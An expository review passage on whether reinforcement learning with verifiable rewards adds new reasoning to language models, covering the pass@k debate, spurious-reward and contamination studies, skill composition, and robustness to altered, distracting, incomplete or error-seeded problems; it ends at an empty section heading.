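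The model's size doesn't seem to cause the limit. When developers instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate reasoning traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation, the resulting model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k.

Part of the narrowing comes from training details that developers can change. Plyusov and colleagues multiplied each update by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct outputs in the group and γ sets the strength of the effect. This gives less weight to problems the model already solves often. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight outputs, it raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 without lowering pass@1. The reward was the same, so how much coverage the model loses depends on more than the reward.

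A more basic worry is that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. They found the same crossing on programming tasks, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

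### Counting only valid traces

Wen and colleagues respond that base models' high pass@k scores in mathematics come mostly from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it, on up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With ordinary pass@k, the base model overtook the trained one as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of K. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

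The other benchmarks gave the reply less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model solved most problems validly within a few attempts, so there was little left to gain. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even by the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because its training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and more varied answers. That may well be the reason, but the stricter measure still doesn't explain Yue and colleagues' 9% gap on Minerva.

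Wen and colleagues had too many long traces to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It judged each trace several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. The trained model scored highly even under the strictest rule. Wen and colleagues also read some of the hardest cases themselves and found that the base model often reached correct answers through bad reasoning.

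The judge's mistakes could help either model. Suppose the base model reaches the correct answer to a problem 20 times, always by flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts one flawed trace in ten. There is an 88% chance that it accepts at least one of the 20, which is enough for the base model to pass that problem under CoT-Pass@K. Mistakes like this help the base model at large K, so they can't explain why it scored lower. But it could have scored lower because the judge wrongly rejected valid traces. A trace has to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge might reject the base model's traces for skipping obvious steps. The judge is also a distilled reasoning model, so it may favour long, explicit traces like the ones it learned to write. A better test would be to have mathematicians mark a sample of traces from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

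Wen and colleagues also cite results that conflict with the idea of a fixed limit. *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, found new reasoning patterns but also reported some loss in pass@k. The *AceReason-Nemotron* report (2025) found gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on recent programming problems.

### Learning to combine skills

On public benchmarks, nobody outside the company that trained the base model knows exactly what it had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills they tested. Each skill was working out what a function does to a string of characters. After a model had learned two functions f and g separately, reinforcement learning taught it to work out combinations g(f(x)) that it had not seen in training. It could also handle combinations of more than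 two functions. The ability to combine skills carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills.

Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. This fairly direct comparison suggests that something about reinforcement learning, perhaps that the model practises on its own attempts, matters for learning to combine skills.

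Whether training adds reasoning depends partly on whether one looks at single steps or whole solutions. Suppose a base model gets each step of a calculation right 70% of the time, and training raises this to 98%. The model could already do every step, so training made an existing ability more reliable. But its chance of getting every step right in a 30-step problem rises from about 1 in 44,000 to 55%. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve only about 2% of them, so it is also correct to say that training let the model solve problems that were out of reach.

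However, reinforcement learning does not always teach models to combine skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained together problems in their invented arithmetic, so that the model had to carry each result into the next problem, and trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if it had first imitated worked examples with two linked problems. If it had seen no linked examples, it did not improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the finding by Yuan and colleagues that separate skills were enough.

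One possible explanation is that the two studies' models differed in how often they combined skills by chance before the reinforcement learning began. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all wrong, so training can reinforce combining two skills only if the model already does it correctly once in a while. Neither set of experiments tests this explanation. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* offers some support, since in its experiments models generalised better after imitating traces that combined several skills than after learning each skill on its own.

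There is similar evidence from ordinary mathematics problems. For *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined two existing problems so that the model needed the answer to one in order to solve the other. They compared training on these pairs with training on the original problems, and tested both versions on chains of three. The average scores were:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
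|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Scores on standard tests also rose. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not always enough for models to combine them.

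Chaining problems is an easy way to combine skills, because the model is given each next step. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that require integrating two skills. Reinforcement learning on each skill separately often raised accuracy on that skill above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed both. The exceptions were pairs of skills that were conceptually close and that training had both reinforced enough. On problems that needed a qualitatively different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

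In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found mixed results on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled with expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)). That may be because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number and operation before it has worked out the rest. If so, it has learned something general about combining operations, but its success still depends on how the expression is structured, which has nothing to do with whether the arithmetic is correct.

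### Rewards with no information in them

The most surprising evidence that training only activates reasoning the model already had comes from runs in which the reward was useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward, and then measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
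|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model at random produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that rewarding correct answers did. Random rewards can't favour good reasoning over bad, so the model must have had most of the ability already. But Llama and OLMo models hardly improved, or got worse, with uninformative rewards, while both OLMo models improved significantly when rewarded for correct answers.

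Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that could explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. Prompting the model to use code also improved its accuracy.

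The increased use of code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from about 49% to 58%. Using code in every answer would have raised it only to 61%, a gain of about 12 points, whereas training with the random reward produced a gain of 21. The model must therefore also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

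One explanation for how random rewards can strengthen a habit is GRPO's limit on the size of each update. A revised version of *Spurious Rewards* calls the resulting effect the clipping bias. Suppose the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by 20% in either direction. For a token that starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68%, but the upper limit would be 102%, which the probability can never reach. The limit therefore blocks some downward pushes but no upward ones. With random rewards, the two would otherwise cancel out on average, so likely tokens drift upwards. The training can then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B happened to be a useful habit.

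In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, that Qwen2.5's training data already included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

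They generated long arithmetic expressions at random, which no model could have memorised, and again trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its performance. So it mattered on new problems whether the reward tracked the correct answer. This result is more relevant to the question of reasons than the original finding, because memory could not help and only the reward changed between runs. In Shao and colleagues' own AIME 2025 results, correct rewards also did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

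Wu and colleagues also report that correct rewards took the model past its previous ceiling on these expressions. In their MATH-500 experiments, they used pass@16 (success within sixteen attempts) as the likely ceiling. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones after hundreds of attempts, far more than sixteen. So the arithmetic result shows that a correct reward does more than retrieve memorised answers, but it doesn't refute the view that training makes rare successes common.

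Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for the process that retrieves memorised answers. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained on uninformative rewards. As such training went on, the model got better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. The researchers then copied internal signals from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. They trace the retrieval to layers 18 to 20. By scaling certain units in these layers, they could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated problems.

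Yan and colleagues' way of sorting problems partly assumes their conclusion. For these tests, they treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but that would include any problem the model had learned to solve by better reasoning. They also treat Minerva as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, whereas Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of its problems from the first 60% of the text. On LiveMathBench, where the model had nothing to remember, Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement on the same questions whichever reward they used. They attributed this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. So contamination can't account for every gain from a useless reward.

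Later work also casts doubt on whether the effect is peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, so there was no problem to solve and no information in the reward. One condition put an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the string, and the other left it out. The results differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. Apparently the instruction was enough to bring out some relevant behaviour, which the random updates could then strengthen.

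*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the cause of these gains as an open question. It mentions evidence that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models generally benefit more, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also rejects the charge of contamination because its training data are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues' charge is about the *test* problems, and a list of sources can't rule out copies of them in an enormous collection of web pages.

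Contamination also affects the dispute about pass@k, since both sides relied mainly on Qwen2.5. A base model that has seen a problem and its solution may recall them on one attempt in a hundred, which raises its score at large k without any reasoning. Wu and colleagues found signs of this on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text. They found no such signs on AIME 2025, which favours Wen and colleagues, whose clearest result is on that test. They also found almost no recall on Minerva, which favours Yue and colleagues, although they tested 7B models there and the 9% gap was measured on a 32B model.

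### Whether base models attempt the problem

Another difficulty for any comparison with a base model is that the model's score may be poor evidence of whether it could have answered correctly. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that pretraining makes a model produce likely text, and a correct answer is not always the most likely continuation of a question. Textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, for example, so a base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why students often choose it. This would be a plausible textbook passage, but it would be scored as a wrong answer.

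Correct outputs can also be misleading, because a model can complete an argument correctly without being sensitive to what makes it valid. Chan and colleagues describe a known mechanism in language models that finds the names in a text, discards those that have already appeared twice and outputs the one left over. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", this mechanism would correctly output C. But it would also output C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where that conclusion doesn't follow.

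If a base model often doesn't try to answer the question, some of the pass@1 gain from training comes only from getting it to answer. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from the model getting used to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a blog post that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the base model with a few examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

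The objection weakens Yue and colleagues' case less than one might expect. They deliberately gave the base models no examples, and report that the outputs were often badly formatted or made no sense. With a better prompt, the base models would probably have caught up sooner. But in their programming comparisons, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, and the same crossing occurred. Those comparisons avoid both this problem and the problem of guessing, so they are the strongest evidence that ordinary RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

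A base model's rare successes don't establish that it has an ability that training then selects. If one output in a thousand is a valid proof, the model may have a method that it seldom uses, or it may have produced likely-looking text that happened to be valid. Pass@k gives the same score in both cases. Researchers could tell them apart by changing the problem slightly and checking whether the rare valid solutions change with it, but few comparisons of base and trained models do this.

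### New mathematical results

In 2026 AI systems also produced mathematical results that were not in the literature. One was about the unit distance problem, the problem of finding the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts that one of its models wrote.

A new theorem has no published solution to recall, so contamination is a poor explanation for these results, and they count against the view that such systems only retrieve memorised answers. They are much weaker evidence about what rewarding correct answers does, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the system. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the ability came from pretraining, from imitating worked solutions, from reinforcement learning, or from the number of attempts the system made. A base model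 also does well at large k by making many attempts and keeping the one that passes checking.

Some of the manuscripts also lack a formal proof, one that a computer has checked line by line, so the claim that their reasoning is valid still rests on human readers. A formal proof shows that the premises support the conclusion, but not how the model found the argument or whether the model would notice if a premise changed. Such results would be evidence about training only if the same model were given the same open problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts.

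### Old habits, new skills and reasons

Whether an ability is new is a separate question from whether it responds to reasons. Suppose the pupil simplifying fractions already knows how to divide top and bottom by a common factor, but does so only one time in ten and otherwise strikes out digits. If marking her answers leads her to divide every time, it has only selected a method she already had. But she will now pass both the stability test and the sensitivity test, because she responds to the relevant facts far more reliably than before.

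A base model's success at large k does not show that it was already responsive to reasons in the sense that matters here. Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, which is a low bar, like Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity. On the graded account, a model that usually follows a valid argument is more responsive than one that does so once in a thousand attempts. So even if Yue and colleagues are right that RLVR mostly makes good solutions more frequent, it can still make models more responsive to reasons on the problems where it works. But the success rate on some problems drops to zero, and a rising average hides that loss.

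Selection can also increase accuracy for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. A random reward makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often because the model already used code often, and the same would happen if code led to wrong answers. The trained model may use code sensibly, but that ability comes from pretraining.

Skills that training adds need the same scrutiny. The models that Yuan and colleagues trained do well under it, because an unseen combination of functions is a changed problem, and the correct output changes whenever one of the functions does. But reward can also teach a model a new rule of thumb. A pupil who practises multiplication on multiple-choice papers might discover a rule she didn't know before, which is to choose the answer by its last digit. Her marks would go up, but she would still miss the change from 37 × 43 to 47 × 43, because both products end in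 1.

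## What happens when the problem is changed

Accuracy on a fixed set of problems would not reveal a weakness like the pupil's last-digit rule. To find one, researchers perturb the problems (alter them in a controlled way) and check whether the answer changes as it should. They can add something irrelevant, change a premise so that the familiar method no longer works, remove a premise the answer depends on, or plant an error in the reasoning so far.

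RLVR can make models better at handling changed premises, but when the familiar method no longer works, the improvement may be no more than their improved mathematical ability would predict. It also makes them less likely to withhold an answer when a premise is missing. Ordinary RLVR seems to give only limited protection against distractions and planted errors, though some evidence suggests that the same reward works better when the training problems contain them.

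A model can score higher on altered problems after training without becoming more robust to the changes. Suppose it solves 40% of the original problems and 20% of the altered ones before training, and 80% and 40% afterward. Its score on the altered problems has doubled, but it still loses half its accuracy when the problems are changed.

### Adding something irrelevant

A bakery sells 14 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and 3 of the afternoon customers are wearing hats. How many loaves does it sell? The answer is 23 because the hats are irrelevant, but a model that has learned to use every number in a word problem might add or subtract the 3 and answer 26 or 20.

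*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) mentions two early benchmarks that altered the school word problems in GSM8K. GSM-IC added irrelevant sentences, and GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers released in 2024, used templates to swap names and numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Apple team also made models less accurate by inserting irrelevant quantities. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the models predate the widespread use of RLVR, so their failures don't show RLVR's effects.

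Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, made distraction part of the training. One model plays two roles, an adversary that writes misleading hints and a reasoner that solves the problems. For each problem, the reasoner makes several attempts without a hint and several with each hint. The adversary's reward for a hint is

success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

If a hint lowers the reasoner's success rate from 80% to 30%, the adversary earns 0.5. On a problem that the reasoner solves only 10% of the time, a hint can earn at most 0.1, so the adversary gains most by misleading the reasoner on problems it can otherwise solve. The reasoner still earns its reward only for correct answers.

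Zhang and colleagues report that this works better than standard reinforcement learning, with average gains of 7.2 to 10.2 points on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. These gains are mostly in plain accuracy, but the researchers also report that the benefit extends to other distracting contexts. Hints from the 4B model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by only about 4 to 5 points.

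A misleading hint is a harder test than an irrelevant detail such as a customer's hat. Someone who trusts the hint's source has some reason to follow it, so a model that gives it a little weight is not necessarily ignoring reasons. The model should still check the hint against the problem, which contains enough information to show that the hint is wrong.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used misleading captions to test models that take both images and text over the course of reinforcement learning. Accuracy with these captions rose steadily during training. Models trained without added captions still did much worse when a caption was misleading, but a model trained with added captions came close to its normal accuracy.

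A likely explanation is that most training problems contain nothing irrelevant. If every number in every problem matters, a model loses no reward by always using them all. This would fit Pang and Wang's result that models derived answers more often when training included problems where trying out answers failed.

### Changing what the answer depends on

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Zoey says Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. If Zoey instead says at least one of them is a knight, both are knaves. Swapping the order of the two original statements does not change the answer.

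*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles like these to train a 7B version of Qwen2.5 that could already follow instructions. The training used fewer than 5,000 puzzles, each with three to seven people, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, more than in any training puzzle, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. An eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing cannot explain the gain.

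To find out whether the model had memorised its training puzzles, Xie and colleagues altered them in the two ways described above, replacing one person's statement or reordering the statements. They then calculated a memorisation score,

accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where accuracy is the share of training puzzles the model solves and consistency is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90% of the puzzles and still solves 80% of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In other words, it solves 18% of the puzzles only in their original form.

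A low score can also come from low accuracy. A model that solves 20% of the puzzles with only 10% consistency also scores 0.18, even though it fails almost every altered puzzle. The score is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, and Xie and colleagues plot it against accuracy on new puzzles.

One study compared reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a form of supervised training. In the supervised training, the model learned to imitate the shortest correct answer that the original model had given to each puzzle. This raised accuracy on new puzzles only slightly, while the memorisation score climbed quickly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, and the memorisation score barely rose or fell.

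A model that becomes more accurate while its memorisation score stays the same has also become more robust. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 90% and its memorisation score stays at 0.1, for example, its consistency must have risen from 50% to 89%.

Xie and colleagues summarise the comparison too broadly when they say that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Their supervised version learned from the untrained model's own shortest correct responses, not from expert solutions. Some of these responses were probably lucky, since a guess at a seven-person puzzle is correct 0.8% of the time and the untrained model was correct only 2% of the time. Both methods selected responses by their answers, so the experiment compares two ways of using an answer check rather than comparing rewarding answers with teaching good reasoning.

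The altered puzzles also leave the method intact, since the model can always work through who might be lying. MATH-Perturb includes changes that defeat the familiar method. One of its problems, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) reproduces, asks for the range of

y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1)

The top factorises into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction simplifies to x + 2, and y can be any number except 1. In the simple variant the bottom is x + 2, so the other factor cancels and y can be any number except −1. In the hard variant the bottom is x, so nothing cancels. The function becomes x + 3 + 2/x, and y can be any number except those strictly between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2. A pupil who has learned to factorise and cancel would notice the change from x + 1 to x + 2 and respond correctly, but would be stuck on the hard variant.

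Huang and colleagues took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and had mathematically trained PhD students write a simple and a hard variant of each. Both variants stay close to the original wording but have a different answer. The models could not run code. Their accuracy, in per cent, included the following:

| Model | Type | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
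| o1-mini | reasoning | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ordinary | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Most models lost little accuracy on the simple variants. Huang and colleagues found that these losses came mainly from problems whose originals are in MATH's public training set, as one would expect from contamination. All the models lost a lot of accuracy on the hard variants, but those are meant to be harder than the originals, so some of the loss would occur even in a model that detected every change.

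The closest comparison in the table is between the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The thinking version was 4 points ahead on the original problems, 8 on the simple variants and 11 on the hard ones, so its advantage appears to grow as the problems change more. However, there was less room to improve on the easier sets. The ordinary version made 33 mistakes on the originals, 48 on the simple variants and 92 on the hard ones, while the thinking version made 21, 25 and 61.

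So it made about a third fewer mistakes on both the originals and the hard variants, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that was simply better at mathematics. Only the simple variants, where it made about half as many mistakes, suggest any extra robustness. The two versions may differ in more than reinforcement learning, and these models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't tell from the table what the reward does.

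Some of the mistakes do show models applying remembered techniques where they no longer fit. In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations. The chance that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. The hard variant asks for the chance that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second sits next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the three must sit together but overlooked the order and answered 1/12. It was correct in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

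In another case, the original problem asked for all integer solutions of an equation, and the variant asked for the smallest solution of a similar one. The correct answer was 10, but in 5 of 20 attempts o1-mini listed both 10 and 13. It had solved the equation correctly but gave every solution, as the original problem had asked. On the graded account of responsiveness, o1-mini responds to the word "smallest", but not reliably.

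Huang and colleagues read a sample of 20 mistakes and estimated that such memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The samples are small, and o1-mini's larger share does not mean it made more errors of this kind, since it made far fewer mistakes overall. As models make fewer slips in algebra and arithmetic, misapplied techniques can become a larger share of the remaining errors.

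Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution before asking for the variant. This helped nearly all of them on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it helped models solve some new problems but also led them into errors on problems they had previously solved, and most gained less than five points overall. This supports the idea that a familiar method can interfere with solving a changed problem, because the prompts differed only in whether they included that method.

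### Removing a premise

Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and then erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? The answer is 7, and the list ran from 1 to 69. Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has more than one answer, because the list could also have run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave a version of the problem without that premise to a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model assumed there were 18 numbers, though nothing in the problem supported this, and used correct algebra to get 37. A reasonable reader sometimes fills a gap in a question with an obvious default, but there is no obvious default for how many numbers are on a blackboard.

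Shi and colleagues tested four models before and after training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each question came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model did not know. On a set of word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that response 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. All four models withheld answers less often after training, on factual questions as well as mathematical ones.

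These before-and-after results are fairly direct evidence that the training weakened the models' ability to notice a gap in a problem, which was already far from reliable. The measure is imperfect because only the exact phrase "I don't know" counted, so a model that pointed out the gap in other words would have scored as if it had missed it.

Puri and colleagues mention an incentive to guess, which explains the direction of the change. If every training problem has an answer, training on any group of outputs that contains a correct one makes refusal less likely.

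To counter this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. The refusal rates are for the unanswerable word problems, and MATH-500 and AMC23 are sets of answerable problems.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary → mixture | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
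| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the four models refused far more often, and the change extended to unanswerable factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about what they do not know. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to refuse more often in general.

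The reward for that simpler habit depends on how many problems are unanswerable. With 10% unanswerable problems, a model that refuses everything earns 0.1 on average. A model that answers everything, with a success rate of p on the answerable problems, earns 0.9p, which is more if p is above about 11%. A model that can tell the two kinds of problem apart earns more than either. With 50% unanswerable problems, refusing everything earns 0.5 and answering everything earns 0.5p. This may be why Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25% with that mixture.

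The accuracy figures show that the models trained on the 10% mixture did not refuse indiscriminately. But the models may still have refused answerable problems that they would have got wrong anyway, and the figures would not reveal this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 25% on a set of olympiad problems, so it could have refused many of them without lowering its score. To show that the models refuse because a premise is missing, researchers would have to report how often the same model refuses each problem with the premise restored.

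Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar effect on a wider range of questions. In their example of a missing premise, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. They tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, a series of openly released models, and found that the model correctly declined to answer a smaller share of unanswerable questions after the RLVR stage. For questions with missing context, though, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model learned to imitate example conversations, so other training stages can also teach a model to answer when it should decline.

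Their most striking figure, an average drop of 24%, comes from a different comparison, which tested DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 against the ordinary models they were built from. Both reasoning models had learned to reason by imitating other models' traces, so the result does not directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. It does show that models can become less likely to hold back from answering even in mathematics and science, where they have become more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but it held back just as often on one set of problems and less often on another.

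The reasoning traces of these models expressed more uncertainty, but the final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks more like a failure of reactivity than of receptivity, since the model detects the reason not to answer but answers anyway.

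Kirichenko and colleagues got models to decline to answer more often by describing in the prompt when they should. This suggests that the models still have some of this ability, although the researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Planting an error

Suppose a geometry problem involves the interior angle of a regular heptagon, and the working so far gives the formula as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of the correct 180(n − 2)/n. With n = 7, the wrong formula gives 252 degrees, which is impossible because the interior angles of a regular polygon are below 180 degrees. A model that responds to reasons should notice the conflict and recheck the formula, whereas one that merely continues from its context will carry the error through to the answer.

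Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tested this with the model Qwen3-4B. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write an opening step with a single mistake, then put that step at the start of Qwen's reasoning. Some mistakes were calculation errors, such as a dropped term, and others were reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule.

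They then trained several versions with GRPO, one on ordinary problems only and the others on both ordinary problems and problems with flawed openings. Every version was rewarded only for a correct final answer, so only the starting text differed. Each score is out of 100 problems.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Ordinary problems only | 41 | 19 |
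| With calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| With reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| With both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Ordinary training appears to have raised plain accuracy by ten points without improving the model's ability to recover from a planted error. Training with both kinds of error gave the same plain accuracy and slightly more robustness. Amjith and colleagues suggest that rewarding answers on clean problems strengthens a model's tendency to continue confidently from any opening.

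The numbers are too small to establish this. The drop from 20 to 19 is a single problem. Each planted-error score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap between 19 and 24 could easily be chance, as Amjith and colleagues acknowledge. Their training runs lasted only 150 steps, and GRPO compared only two outputs per problem. The safest reading is that scores rose substantially on ordinary problems without a similar rise on problems with planted errors.

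*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reported a more encouraging result for models that take images. It also put wrong reasoning in the prompt, and accuracy with those prompts rose steadily during training. Accuracy without the wrong reasoning rose too, so part of the gain may come from the models getting better at the tasks in general. The two studies used different models, tasks and training data, any of which could explain why only one found an improvement.

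There is also a reason to expect ordinary training to help with a model's *own* mistakes. A model that makes an error early in its reasoning, notices it and reaches the correct answer earns the full reward, and one that does not notice usually earns nothing. But those are the kinds of mistake that the model tends to make, in its own words. A mistake from GPT-4o-mini may look different, and ordinary training gives no practice with it. (*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tries another remedy, which rewards reasoning that transfers well when something else continues it.)

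### Newer models and the dispute with Apple

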